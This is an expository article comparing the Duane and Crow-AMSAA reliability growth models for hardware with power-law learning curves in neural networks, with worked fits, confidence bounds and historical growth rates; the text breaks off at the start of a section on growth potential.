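# Duane and Crow-AMSAA Reliability Growth Compared with Neural Learning Curves

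## Reliability growth and learning curves: the basic ideas

Reliability growth is the improvement in a product's reliability that comes from running it, finding out why it fails and changing the design. J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, described the best-known pattern in the subject in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964). The failure rates of several quite different machines had fallen in much the same way during development, roughly as a power of total test hours. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues reported a similar pattern in neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI. The networks' errors fell roughly as a power of the amount of training data. Both papers use the term "learning curve".

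The similarity raises the question of whether the two curves describe the same kind of process or only share a shape. Another question is what we can learn from the hardware record about reaching very low failure rates, down to the one failure in a billion hours required of flight-critical systems in aviation.

### Failures, fixes and the time between failures

A hypothetical prototype generator has three faults. In every 1,000 hours of operation, a connector shakes loose about 20 times, a seal leaks 4 times and a bracket cracks once. Each of these is a failure mode, a distinct way for a system to fail that recurs at its own rate until someone fixes it. The generator's failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of operating time at a given moment, is the sum of the three rates, or 25 failures per 1,000 hours. Its mean time between failures (MTBF) is one divided by the intensity,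 or 40 hours.

When the engineers run the generator, the connector will probably fail first, after about 50 hours. If they replace it with an identical one, they have made a repair, and the failure intensity doesn't change. The US Department of Defense's handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) reserves the word "fix" for a change to the design, the procedures or the manufacturing process. Suppose the engineers fit a locking connector that comes loose only a quarter as often. The fix effectiveness factor, the fraction by which a fix reduces the rate of its failure mode, is then 0.75, close to the 70 percent average given in RIAC's *Reliability Growth*, a fact sheet from a US defence reliability centre. The connector's failure rate drops from 20 to 5 per 1,000 hours, the total rate drops from 25 to 10, and the MTBF rises from 40 hours to 100.

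Then the test resumes, in a loop engineers call test-analyze-fix. The seal leaks about once in 250 hours, and an equally good fix for it brings the MTBF to 143 hours. The bracket may not crack for 1,000 hours, and fixing it adds only another 17. That fix prevents a twentieth as many failures as the connector fix did, after a wait twenty times as long. In a 2015 review of US defence testing, the National Academies say that early tests bring the largest gains because the most common failure modes turn up soonest and matter most.

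With an MTBF of 160 hours, the generator has reached its growth potential, the MTBF that results when engineers have found every failure mode they mean to address and fixed each with the usual effectiveness. Raising it further would take better fixes or a different design. Real systems have many more than three failure modes, and nobody knows them all beforehand. Managers may decide to leave some modes alone, such as those in off-the-shelf parts, and a fix can introduce a new failure mode.

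Because the design keeps changing, a test yields two MTBFs. *Duane plots*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, works through a 1,500-hour test with eight failures, the first at hour 33 and the last at hour 1,499. Dividing total time by total failures gives a "cumulative" MTBF of about 187 hours. But most of the early failures occurred in a version of the machine that has since been changed. The "instantaneous" MTBF, which is one divided by the current failure intensity, was 333 hours by the end of the test.

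### Training sets, loss and two kinds of curve

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training automatically adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples, called the training set. The loss is a number that measures how far off the outputs are. Users need the network to perform well on examples it never trained on, so researchers hold some examples back from training and measure the test error on those.

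Some error, called the irreducible error, remains however much data researchers add. For example, a blurred photograph may fit two labels equally well, and the people who labelled the examples will have made mistakes. The rest of the loss is the reducible loss, which more data, parameters or training can remove.

A learning curve plots the error or loss of fully trained models against the size of their training sets, with a separate model at each point. Hestness and colleagues shuffled a large dataset and took subsets of it, each roughly twice the size of the one before. They looked for the best model they could train on each subset, and scored all the models on one fixed set of examples that appeared in none of the subsets. People new to the field often confuse learning curves with training curves, which follow a single model on a single dataset as the number of training steps increases.

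With very little data, a model can do no better than guess, and the learning curve is flat. With more data, error falls over a long range as a power of the amount of data. The curve should finally level off at the irreducible error, although as of 2017 Hestness and colleagues had seen this last stage only in toy problems.

### Power laws and the price of a factor of ten

Two quantities follow a power law when one is proportional to a fixed power of the other. For failure intensity after *T* hours of testing, and for reducible loss after training on *D* examples, the laws are:

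failure intensity = *k* × *T*^(−α)

reducible loss = *A* × *D*^(−*b*)

The constants *k* and *A* set the level. The steepness comes from α, which reliability engineers call the growth rate, and from *b*, the data exponent. Taking logarithms of the hardware law gives

log(failure intensity) = log *k* − α × log *T*

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On log-log axes equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000, and any power law plots as a straight line. Ordinary axes give a less encouraging picture, with fast gains at the start and slower and slower ones after. For this reason SaRS's *Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter of a British defence manual, calls "growth rate" a misleading name for α: the MTBF climbs ever more slowly even while α stays the same.

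Duane's plots used the cumulative failure rate, which is total failures divided by total hours, *T*. If that rate falls as *T*^(−α), the number of failures grows as *T*^(1−α), and differentiating shows that the present failure intensity is (1 − α) times the cumulative rate. The two rates plot as parallel lines on log-log axes. In NIST's example α is 0.437, so dividing the cumulative mean time between failures, 187 hours, by 0.563 gives the current value of 333 hours.

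The cost of improvement follows directly. Suppose *T*₁ hours of testing have brought the intensity to some level and the engineers want a tenth of it. They need a total *T*₂ such that (*T*₂/*T*₁)^(−α) = 1/10, and therefore

*T*₂/*T*₁ = 10^(1/α)

The same steps with *b* in place of α give the multiple of training data. This multiple depends on the slope but not on the starting level.

| Slope (α or *b*) | Test time or data needed to halve intensity or reducible loss | Test time or data needed to cut it tenfold |
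|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.46 | 4.5 times | about 150 times |
| 0.34 | 7.7 times | about 870 times |
| 0.28 | 12 times | about 3,700 times |
| 0.07 | about 20,000 times | about 10^14 times |

By NIST's rule of thumb, most hardware tests give slopes between 0.3 and 0.6. The slope in the bottom row is close to what Hestness and colleagues measured for models that predict the next word of a text.

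Slight differences in slope move the bill a good deal. SaRS gives the case of equipment that starts with an MTBF of 60 hours and has a target of 600. With α at 0.40 the test takes 9,000 hours; at 0.41 it takes 7,600. (Both totals are well below what the table would suggest, because the manual states the starting MTBF as a cumulative figure, at hour 100, and the target as an instantaneous one. Comparing like with like, a tenfold gain at 0.40 takes 316 times the test time.)

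*Do a Duane*, a 1976 article by Hill, a Royal Navy engineer, gives a real example. A prototype diesel generator had reached about 1,100 hours between defects after 4,000 hours of testing. Hill extended the line on the plot and estimated that reaching 5,000 hours between defects would take 30,000 hours of testing in total. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.75, which is unusually steep. Hill acknowledged that the plot was optimistic because it left out four defects whose causes were not fixed at the first occurrence.

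These calculations all assume that the line stays straight. For neural networks, the rule covers only the reducible loss, so total error flattens sooner. For hardware, Jones (2022) argues in the NASA conference paper *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* that growth usually stops once the failure rate is low enough, leaving a constant rate from failure modes that are rare or that nobody can correct.

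Exponential improvement is much faster than power-law improvement in the long run, because each further tenfold gain takes the same amount of time. For example, suppose the failure intensities of two machines both fall tenfold between hour 100 and hour 10,000. If the first machine improves exponentially, it gains its next factor of ten by about hour 20,000 and another by about hour 30,000. If the second follows a power law, its slope is 0.5, and it reaches the same two gains at hour one million and hour 100 million.

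Over a short test, a power law and an exponential can be hard to tell apart, and some engineers have preferred the exponential. Jaaskelainen (1982), of Nokia Electronics, showed that a constant ratio of failure rates between successive tests gives a curve on Duane's axes, and reported that models with an exponential form agreed well with practice. Jones, in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, uses "exponential" loosely, for the kind of decline that Duane's power law describes.

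### From aircraft assembly to neural networks

The production learning curve, the oldest of these curves, plots the labour needed to build each unit against the number of units built so far. According to Hirschmann's *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), an article for business managers, the commander of an American air base reportedly noticed the pattern in 1925, and an aircraft manufacturer made it public in 1936. Later studies of aircraft assembly found that the fourth plane took 80 percent as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80 percent as much as the fourth, and so on. This "80 percent curve" is a power law with a slope of about 0.32.

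T. P. Wright, director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, published it. In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina re-examined a famous wartime case, the B-17 bombers that Boeing built in Seattle. Direct labour fell from 142,837 hours per airframe in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, and a conventional fit gives a slope of 0.472. Mishina doubts that such a fit reveals much about learning. Factories tend to speed up production over time, so total output and the rate of output rise together, and the effect of practice is hard to separate from economies of scale. The problem remains, and Ahern and Ritschel (2025) ask whether cost estimates for US Air Force programs should also include the production rate.

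Duane's title very probably borrows from this tradition. Wright's hypothesis concerned the cumulative average labour cost, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Duane's plots similarly used the cumulative failure rate. General Electric also had direct experience of the production curve, since one of Hirschmann's examples is a maintenance job at one of its plants that followed a 76 percent curve.

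Duane wanted to settle a practical disagreement about failure data. Designers preferred to ignore failures they believed they had corrected, whereas reliability engineers saw those failures as the only meaningful data. If reliability improved along a predictable line, both groups could use the whole record. In the introduction that RIAC reprints, Duane described the process as "one of learning through failures" and proposed a learning curve to measure it. His evidence came from five types of equipment, including hydromechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine.

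Duane's method fits a line through points without accounting for chance. In the 1970s, Larry Crow of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) developed what is now called the Crow-AMSAA model, which treats failures as random events whose expected rate follows Duane's power law. Its shape parameter β equals 1 − α, where α is Duane's α. The model let engineers put confidence limits on an estimate and test whether their data fitted the law. In 2015 the National Academies described it as the industry standard in US defence procurement.

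In machine learning, the theory came well before large-scale measurements. Mathematical work from the 1980s and 1990s mostly predicted that error would fall with a slope of 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, used about 50 years of processor time to test translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They found power laws in all four, mostly with slopes between 0.07 and 0.35. No existing theory explained these slopes. Improved network designs moved the line down without making it steeper.

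## Fitting the Duane and Crow-AMSAA models to a test record

A reliability test produces a list of failure times and a total running time. Duane's and Crow's methods both reduce these data to a level and a slope, from which engineers calculate the current MTBF. Duane's method needs only log-log graph paper. Crow's takes more arithmetic but also estimates the uncertainty in the result, which is large for the number of failures in a typical test.

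### Duane's line

Let *N*(*t*) be the number of failures in the first *t* hours of testing. Duane's postulate is that the cumulative failure rate follows a power law:

*N*(*t*)/*t* = λ*t*^(−α)

The present intensity, the derivative of *N*(*t*), is (1 − α) times this rate, and therefore

instantaneous MTBF = cumulative MTBF / (1 − α)

To find α, an engineer calculates *N*(*t*)/*t* at each failure, plots the points and fits a line by eye or by least squares. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* points out that the line can't show whether a change in MTBF is bigger than chance would produce. The usual regression statistics don't help much either, because each point includes all earlier failures, so the points aren't independent.

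### Crow's random process

Crow kept the power law but applied it to the expected number of failures:

expected failures by time *t* = λ*t*^β

intensity = λβ*t*^(β−1)

The actual number of failures varies around the expected number according to the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events in a given period. If the expected number is 10, the actual number will be between 5 and 15 about nine times in ten. Statisticians call this a non-homogeneous Poisson process ("NHPP" in software manuals) because the intensity changes with time.

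The Department of Defense handbook justifies the power law's smooth curve as an approximation to a series of steps. The machine stays the same between design changes, so its failure intensity should be constant until the next change moves it to a new level.

The model also assumes that the numbers of failures in separate stretches of testing are independent. This is a little odd for test-analyze-fix, because a stretch that happens to have no failures gives the engineers nothing to fix. In the model, the failure intensity still falls just as much as it would over a stretch with many failures.

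Suppose *F* failures occur at times *X*₁ to *X*_F in a test that stops at a preset time *T*. The maximum-likelihood estimates, which are the parameter values that make the observed record most probable, are

β = *F* / Σ ln(*T*/*X*ᵢ)

λ = *F* / *T*^β

β is one divided by the average of ln(*T*/*X*ᵢ). When failures arrive at a steady rate, that average is about 1. When they cluster near the start of the test, the ratios *T*/*X*ᵢ are larger, so the average rises above 1 and β drops below 1, indicating that reliability is improving.

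### A 300-hour test of two prototypes

The handbook's example is a test of two prototypes whose design changed during testing. The method adds their running times to get a cumulative test time for each failure. The fifth failure came when the first prototype had run 20.5 hours and the second 0.9, so it is recorded at 21.4 hours. The handbook lists 27 failures, at 2.6, 16.5, 16.5, 17.0, 21.4, 29.1, 33.3, 56.5, 63.1, 70.6, 73.0, 77.7, 93.9, 95.5, 98.1, 101.1, 132.0, 142.2, 147.7, 149.0, 167.2, 190.7, 193.0, 198.7, 251.9, 282.5 and 286.1 hours. Testing stopped at 300 hours.

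The logarithms ln(300/*X*ᵢ) add up to 37.69. The rest follows:

β = 27 / 37.69 = 0.716

λ = 27 / 300^0.716 = 0.454

intensity at 300 hours = 0.716 × 27/300 = 0.0645 failures per hour

instantaneous MTBF = 1 / 0.0645 = 15.5 hours

The cumulative MTBF is 300/27, or 11.1 hours, and dividing it by 0.716 gives the same 15.5. The growth rate is 0.284.

The 2011 handbook gives different answers. Its text refers to 45 failures and reports a β of 0.826 and an MTBF of 8.07 hours, but these results can't come from the 27 times in its table. ReliaWiki's *Multiple Systems (Known Operating Times) Data Reference Example* reproduces the matching results from the 2009 edition, which are 0.716, 0.454 and 15.5 hours. The 2011 MTBF is about half the correct value.

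Splitting the test into 50-hour blocks shows how closely the curve follows the record.

| Hours | Failures observed | Failures expected from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 50–100 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 100–150 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 150–200 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 200–250 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 250–300 | 3 | 3.3 |

### Bias, confidence bounds and goodness of fit

The maximum-likelihood estimate of β is too high on average, so it understates growth. The bias is largest when there are few failures. For a test that stops at a preset time, the handbook's correction is to multiply the estimate by (*F* − 1)/*F*. Here the correction lowers β from 0.716 to 0.690 and raises the MTBF to 16.1 hours.

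Confidence bounds show the range of values that fit the record reasonably well. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds* gives Crow's formulas for the bounds on β, which use the chi-squared distribution with 2*F* degrees of freedom. Applied to the corrected estimate, they give a 90 percent interval for β of 0.51 to 0.96. The corresponding interval for the growth rate runs from 0.04, which is hardly any growth, to 0.49. For the MTBF at the end of the test, an approximate formula in NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives a range of about 10 to 26 hours.

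If engineers stop the test after a preset number of failures rather than at a preset time, the last failure time equals *T* by design and carries no information about the slope. The correction is then stronger, (*F* − 2)/*F*. According to the documentation of the statistics program JMP (2026), the interval for the final MTBF is exact for such a test but conservative, meaning slightly too wide, for a test that stops at a preset time.

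Project managers have to allow for this much noise, because a program that is on track can easily appear to be behind. In one of the handbook's planning examples, a program aims for an MTBF of 70 hours after 1,875 hours of testing, with a growth rate of 0.25. The true MTBF at hour 1,000 should then be about 60 hours. In the handbook's simulation of 2,500 test histories that follow this plan exactly, a fifth gave an estimate of 46 hours or less at that point.

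To check whether the power law suits the data at all, the handbook uses a Cramér–von Mises test. If the model is right, the values (*X*ᵢ/*T*)^β should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test adds up the squared departures from even spacing:

*C* = 1/(12*F*) + Σ [(*X*ᵢ/*T*)^β − (2*i* − 1)/(2*F*)]²

This formula uses the corrected β. For the 27 failures, *C* is 0.091, below the critical value of 0.218 at the 5 percent significance level, so there is no statistical reason to reject the model.

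Passing a goodness-of-fit test is only weak evidence that the model fits. When inspectors know only how many failures occurred in each interval, they compare observed and expected counts with a chi-squared test. The handbook does this for an aircraft inspected every 20 flight hours, which had 49 failures in its first 100 hours. The second interval had 16 failures, compared with an expected 10, and the third had 5, compared with an expected count of about 9. The model still passed, because the test statistic was 5.5, below the critical value of 7.8.

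### Why this is not a Weibull lifetime model

Crow's intensity, λβ*t*^(β−1), has the same formula as the failure rate in the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of parts such as bearings, so some older papers call Crow's model a "Weibull process". However, Crow's model describes one system that fails repeatedly, whereas a lifetime model describes many similar parts that each fail once. In Crow's model, *t* is the total test time since the program began, not the age of a part. ReliaSoft warns that statistical procedures for the Weibull distribution don't apply to Crow's model.

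The β in a Crow-AMSAA fit depends on the order of the gaps between failures. NIST gives a record of ten failures, at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours, in a test that ended at hour 1,500. The corrected β is 0.48, which is strong growth. Reversing the order of the ten gaps raises the corrected β to 1.84, and the machine appears to be deteriorating fast. A Weibull distribution fitted to the gaps would be the same in both cases, because it ignores their order.

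In a 1984 book, Ascher and Feingold used simple examples to show that conclusions can be badly wrong when analysts treat the gaps between failures as independent draws from one distribution even though the gaps have a trend. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, traces the warning to that book and describes the common practice as testing for a trend first and using a process such as Crow's if there is one.

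The two models also predict different failure rates after the test. A part with a Weibull shape parameter below 1 becomes less likely to fail as it ages. A system that leaves a growth test stops improving because nobody is changing its design any more. As the National Academies explain, its future failures should arrive at the constant rate reached at the end of the test. For the two prototypes, that would be about one failure every 15.5 hours for as long as the design stays fixed, ignoring wear.

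### How little ten failures determine

Jones reprints the start of a 56-failure record that Crow used as an illustration. The first ten failures came at 0.7, 3.7, 13.2, 15.0, 17.6, 25.3, 47.5, 54.0, 54.5 and 56.4 hours. If the engineers had stopped the test at the tenth failure, the logarithms ln(56.4/*X*ᵢ) would sum to 12.11, giving a β of 10/12.11, or 0.83. Multiplying by 8/10 to correct for bias lowers β to 0.66. The growth rate, 1 − β, is 0.17 before the correction and 0.34 after.

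A least-squares line through the ten points on Duane's plot gives a third answer, 0.49. These differences have a huge effect on any forecast.

| Method | Growth rate | Test time needed to cut intensity tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Line on Duane's plot | 0.49 | about 110 times |
| Crow's model, corrected | 0.34 | about 890 times |
| Crow's model, uncorrected | 0.17 | about 560,000 times |

The data aren't enough to show which is right. *Random sets and exact confidence regions* (Martin, 2013) derives an exact interval for β in a test that stops after a preset number of failures. For these ten times, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.39 to 1.19. The growth rate could therefore be as high as 0.61, or it could be negative, which would mean the machine is getting worse. The goodness-of-fit test doesn't help either, since the record passes easily, with a statistic of about 0.07 against a limit of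 0.21.

The apparent growth also depends heavily on one failure mode. ReliaSoft's *Test-Fix-Find-Test Data Reference Example* labels each failure in the record with its mode. The first three failures share a mode that doesn't recur among the other seven. Without those three, the corrected β is 1.4 and there is no sign of improvement. Five of the ten failures came from modes that the engineers didn't fix until after the test, so those fixes can't have contributed to growth during it.

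Ten failures can be enough to show that a machine is improving. In NIST's ten-failure record, the 90 percent interval for the growth rate is roughly 0.16 to 0.71, which excludes zero. But the interval is too wide for a useful forecast, because a tenfold gain in mean time between failures could require 26 times the original test time or more than two million times.

### Where a good-looking fit can mislead

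Cumulative averages change slowly, so their plots are smooth. Peck (1985), in *Extension of the Duane Plotting Technique*, counted this smoothing as an advantage when plotting the early failures of integrated circuits. But it can hide the fact that improvement has stopped. If a machine has a burst of early failures and then none, *N* stays fixed while *t* increases, so *N*/*t* falls as 1/*t*. On log-log axes, this is a straight line with a slope of −1, even though nothing has changed since the burst.

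The same thing happens in a milder form when failures continue at a steady rate. Jones constructs a case with about ten early failures by time 6, on top of a constant rate of 0.5 failures per unit of time. The machine doesn't improve after time 6, but the cumulative rate still falls from 2.0 at time 7 to 0.76 at time 40. A power law fitted to the whole curve has a slope of 0.50, in the middle of the usual range for hardware tests. Duane's formula then puts the current intensity at 0.38, when it is actually 0.5.

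A Duane plot can look persuasive even when the data are consistent with no growth. For the ten early failures in Crow's record, the least-squares line accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the points, but the exact interval for the growth rate includes zero. *Properties of the Duane plot for repairable systems* (Rigdon, 2002) proved that neither a power-law process nor a straight Duane plot implies the other.

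Part of the problem is that the first few points, at the left-hand end of the plot, tend to make a fitted line too steep. Under Crow's model, the first failure lies on average at about 1.8 times the true line's value, the second at 1.3 times and the tenth at 1.05 times (averaging the logarithms).

Crow's model also has a problem at time zero, because when β is below 1 the formula gives an infinite intensity at the start of the test, which is impossible for a real machine. The expected number of failures stays finite, so the fit still works, but early failures strongly influence it. In the ten-failure record, the failure at 0.7 hours contributes more than a third of the sum that determines β. If the machine had run for one unrecorded hour before the official start, adding that hour to every recorded time would lower the corrected growth rate from 0.34 to 0.26. For planning, the Department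 of Defense handbook avoids the problem by assuming that MTBF is constant over an initial period and grows only afterward.

Reliability actually improves in steps, but under the power law it rises continuously while the machine runs, even when nobody is changing the design, and continues smoothly from one test phase to the next. The National Academies point out that the big gains often come between phases, when engineers install a batch of fixes. The handbook therefore restricts the model to tracking growth within a single phase and says it won't fit if fixes cause large jumps. The model also doesn't count the improvement expected from fixes that engineers have postponed. Sen and Bhattacharyya proposed a version in 1993 that keeps Duane's pattern but lets reliability rise only when the design changes.

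A growth curve also depends on the test conditions. The National Academies give the example of a system first tested in the cold, where engineers find and fix several failure modes. If the next test is in the heat, the measured reliability may fall even though the design has improved. Laboratory tests can likewise give a considerably higher MTBF than later field tests. Fitting one line to results from different conditions would mix changes in the system with changes in its environment.

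### Comparing like with like

Each point on a neural learning curve describes one finished model and doesn't include the mistakes of models trained on smaller datasets. The comparable quantity for hardware is the instantaneous failure intensity, because the cumulative rate includes the failures of earlier versions.

If the power law holds exactly, mistaking the cumulative failure rate for the current rate makes the level wrong but doesn't affect the slope. For the two prototypes, it gives 0.090 failures per hour instead of 0.0645. If improvement has slowed or stopped, the slope is wrong too. In Jones's constructed case, the cumulative rate has a slope of 0.50 while the true intensity is flat. A neural learning curve would show such a plateau directly, unless a researcher averaged each model's error with the errors of all the models trained on less data.

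The data exponent *b* describes only the reducible loss, whereas Duane's α normally describes all failures, including those from modes that nobody intends to fix. A fair comparison therefore requires subtracting a floor from both curves or from neither.

The instantaneous intensity is also much harder to measure than a neural network's error. The direct method is to count recent failures. The two-prototype test had three failures in its last 100 hours, which gives an estimated MTBF of 33 hours, but the 90 percent interval runs from 13 to 122 hours. Crow's model uses all 27 failures and gives a narrower interval of 10 to 26 hours, but it assumes that the power law holds. Researchers who train neural networks rarely have to assume a power law to get a precise estimate, because they can test each network separately on thousands of examples and check whether the errors follow one.

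## What decades of hardware test programs recorded

Since the 1960s, engineers have fitted growth curves to tests of jet engines, missiles, radars, computers and other machines. Most reported growth rates fall between about 0.2 and 0.65. US Army estimates suggest that MTBF typically tripled or quadrupled over a development program, so the records are little help in predicting much larger gains.

### Duane's figure of 0.5

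*Reliability Growth Projection* (Nutt, 1978), a report for the US Army's missile command, puts the growth rates of Duane's five product groups close to 0.5. The Department of Defense handbook says that 0.5 was the most common value in the data and that Duane suggested engineers could use it for any system. The handbook calls this suggestion unrealistic because growth rates in later programs varied widely.

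In 1970, Selby and Miller of General Electric proposed a planning procedure that assumed a vigorous reliability program would have a growth rate of 0.5 and a starting MTBF of 10 percent of the predicted value. The US Navy adopted their approach and published a guide to it in 1975. Nutt recommended that managers use 0.5, as typical of the defence industry, unless they had reason to expect slower growth.

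In Nutt's worked example, a system with a predicted MTBF of 100 hours has an actual MTBF of 20 hours after its first 100 hours of testing. That is the 10 percent starting value, converted from cumulative to instantaneous MTBF. With a growth rate of 0.5, the system reaches its predicted MTBF after 2,500 hours, or 25 months at 100 hours a month. With a growth rate of 0.34, the handbook's average for systems tested by the hour or mile, it would need about 11,400 hours, or nine and a half years.

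### Growth rates in later programs

The Department of Defense handbook gives historical growth rates for two kinds of system. For missiles, which can be used only once, engineers count firings instead of hours.

| Type of system | Mean | Median | Range | Testing needed to cut failures tenfold, across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.27–0.64 | 37 to 5,100 times |
| Systems tested by time or distance | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.23–0.53 | 77 to 22,000 times |

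The handbook gives the missile mean as .046, which must be a misprint for 0.46 because it is far below the bottom of the missile range.

Some of this variation is probably noise. The two-prototype test had 27 failures, and its 90 percent interval for the growth rate still ran from 0.04 to 0.49, wider than the whole historical range for systems tested by time or distance. Many programs have even fewer failures. In a planning example in the British *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a 6,000-hour test produces between 14 and 20 failures, depending on the growth rate. The Department of Defense handbook doesn't give the number of failures behind each historical estimate, so it's impossible to work out how much the true growth rates differed.

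Missile programs have especially little data because they usually fire only a small number of missiles, so Nutt doubted that Duane's model applied to them at all. He suggested adjusting the reliability record of a similar missile by judgement. In his made-up example, using one propulsion system instead of two multiplies the expected failure rate by 0.25, a complex seeker multiplies it by 3, and a severely limited test program multiplies it by 1.5.

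Effort also accounts for some of the variation. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* treats the growth rate largely as a measure of how well a program finds and corrects faults. A rate of 0.1 means managers gave reliability little thought and fixed only the faults that happened to turn up, while 0.6 means a vigorous test program with fast corrective action and active management support. Most programs fall between 0.35 and 0.5, according to the manual, which advises planners to assume 0.4.

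The growth rate also depends on which failures the engineers count. ReliaSoft's *Duane Model*, a page of software documentation, lists slopes from the literature and from growth tests:

| Equipment | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| Computer system, actual record | 0.24 |
| Same, with easily found failures eliminated | 0.26 |
| Same, with all known failure causes eliminated | 0.36 |
| Afterburning turbojet | 0.35 |
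| Aircraft generator | 0.38 |
| Rocket engine | 0.46 |
| Turbojet without afterburner | 0.48 |
| Mainframe computer | 0.50 |
| Aerospace electronics, all malfunctions | 0.57 |
| Same, relevant failures only | 0.65 |
| Attack radar | 0.60 |
| Complex hydromechanical system | 0.60 |

Depending on which failures are counted, a tenfold improvement in the computer system takes about 15,000 times or about 600 times as much test time. It is reasonable to exclude some failures, such as those caused by the test equipment or the operator. But engineers usually decide what to exclude after seeing the failures, and a program under pressure has an incentive to exclude more. Leaving out four defects also improved Hill's plot of the diesel generator.

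ReliaSoft also notes that no theory predicts the growth rate of a new machine from its characteristics. Planners therefore have to use a value from earlier programs, whose growth rates differed.

### Jones's case for an early plateau

In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones used 14 sets of failure times, each with at least seven failures, to test the idea that growth usually stops early. Four sets showed no growth, and their cumulative failure rates ended two to five times higher than they began. In the other ten, the rate fell to between 2.4 and 53 percent of its initial value, with an average of 17 percent.

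Jones concludes that nine of those ten sets fit a two-phase model, in which a short burst of early failures is followed by a constant failure rate. The burst lasts about six failures, and the constant rate is typically 10 to 20 percent of the initial peak. If this is right, the straight line on a Duane plot results mostly from averaging, and hardware under test doesn't follow a power law.

To test the model, Jones subtracted the final cumulative rate from the whole curve and fitted a power law to the remainder. If the model is right, the remainder reflects only the early burst and should fall as 1/*t*, a slope of 1. The fitted slopes for the nine sets were between 0.93 and 1.18.

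#### Postponed fixes in Crow's record

Jones's main illustration is Crow's 56-failure record, which covers 400 hours of testing. The Department of Defense handbook labels each failure according to what the engineers did about its mode. Sorting the failures by label gives a different picture from the total:

| What the engineers did about the mode | Failures in hours 0–200 | Failures in hours 200–400 |
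|---|---|---|
| Fixed it during the test | 12 | 2 |
| Postponed the fix until the test ended | 15 | 17 |
| Never fixed it | 2 | 8 |
| All failures | 29 | 27 |

Three-quarters of the 56 failures came from modes that nobody changed during the test. These failures increased from 17 to 25, which could easily be chance if their true rate was constant. Failures from the modes that engineers fixed during the test fell from 12 to 2. Crow's model gives a growth rate of about 0.5 when fitted to those 14 failures alone, but only 0.07 when fitted to all 56.

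The handbook describes even the 0.07 as statistically significant, but the usual chi-squared test gives 121 with 112 degrees of freedom. A machine with a constant failure rate would show at least this much apparent growth about a quarter of the time.

The flat rate in this record therefore comes mainly from a decision to postpone fixes. The sorted figures may exaggerate the contrast if engineers tended to fix early failures immediately and postpone later ones, as the handbook warns some programs do. But in Crow's record the two groups of modes appeared at fairly similar times. Ten of the 12 modes that engineers fixed during the test had appeared by 200 hours, as had 11 of the 16 whose fixes they postponed.

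The handbook projects that the MTBF will jump from 7.7 hours to 10.8 once the engineers install the 16 postponed fixes. Jones's model does not account for this jump because it treats the constant rate as the end of growth.

#### The effect of subtracting the final rate

Jones's method also overestimates slopes. If a machine follows an exact power law with a growth rate of 0.5 and its test stops at the 16th failure, subtracting the final cumulative rate and fitting a line to the first 15 failures gives a slope of 0.90. By Jones's standard, this is a nearly perfect example of a plateau, although the machine was still improving when the test stopped.

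The distortion is smaller in longer records. With 27 failures, the same calculation gives 0.64, so subtraction alone can't explain slopes near 1 in the largest sets. A bigger problem in Crow's record is that, at each of the first ten failures, the count is only 0.6 to 2.6 higher than a constant rate of 0.135 per hour would have produced. Dividing a roughly constant excess by *t* gives a slope near 1 whatever caused the excess, and an excess of one or two failures could easily be due to chance.

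Jones acknowledges that the result is sensitive to the rate subtracted. For the first five failures in Crow's record, the slope is 0.55 with nothing subtracted, 0.84 with 0.16 subtracted and 1.23 with 0.22 subtracted. Jones chooses 0.1965 as the best estimate because it brings the slope to 0.998, but the cumulative rate at the end of the test was 0.14.

#### How much the 14 sets can show

Jones counts a set as growing if its final cumulative rate is lower than its initial one. The initial rate can depend on a single event. In Crow's record it is 1.43 failures per hour because the first failure came after 0.7 hours. Random waiting times are shorter than average more often than they are longer, so a machine with a constant failure rate would pass this test about 64 percent of the time if the initial rate were calculated from its first failure. About nine of 14 such machines would appear to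 improve, compared with the ten sets that Jones counted as growing.

The definition of the growth period has a similar weakness. Jones says the period ends when the cumulative rate drops below twice its final value, and finds that it usually takes up a quarter to a half of the test. In a power law with a growth rate of 0.5, the cumulative rate also reaches that threshold a quarter of the way through the test, even though growth continues to the end.

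Two of the 14 sets seem to be from the same test. Both have 27 failures and come from the handbook page that describes the two-prototype test. Their initial rates, 0.385 (1/2.6) and 5.556 (5/0.9), result from dividing the shared failure count by each prototype's running time separately. One set is among the nine that fit the model, and the other is the only growing set that doesn't.

Ten more sets come from a military handbook on test methods. Nine of them end with a cumulative rate between 0.68 and 0.87, which would be a strange coincidence for unrelated machines. The handbook may give times in multiples of a required MTBF, or the sets may be teaching examples. All four sets without growth come from this handbook, whose title covers qualification and production tests as well as development. As Jones says, there is no reason to expect growth in a test that only measures reliability.

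The re-analysis therefore doesn't show that growth usually ends early. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* reports that growth often doesn't level off for several thousand hours, if it does at all. But this isn't strong evidence against a plateau, because the manual warns that Duane plots are insensitive to changes late in a test.

### Growth potential

Growth potential gives a better argument for a ceiling, because it doesn't depend on the shape of a noisy curve.

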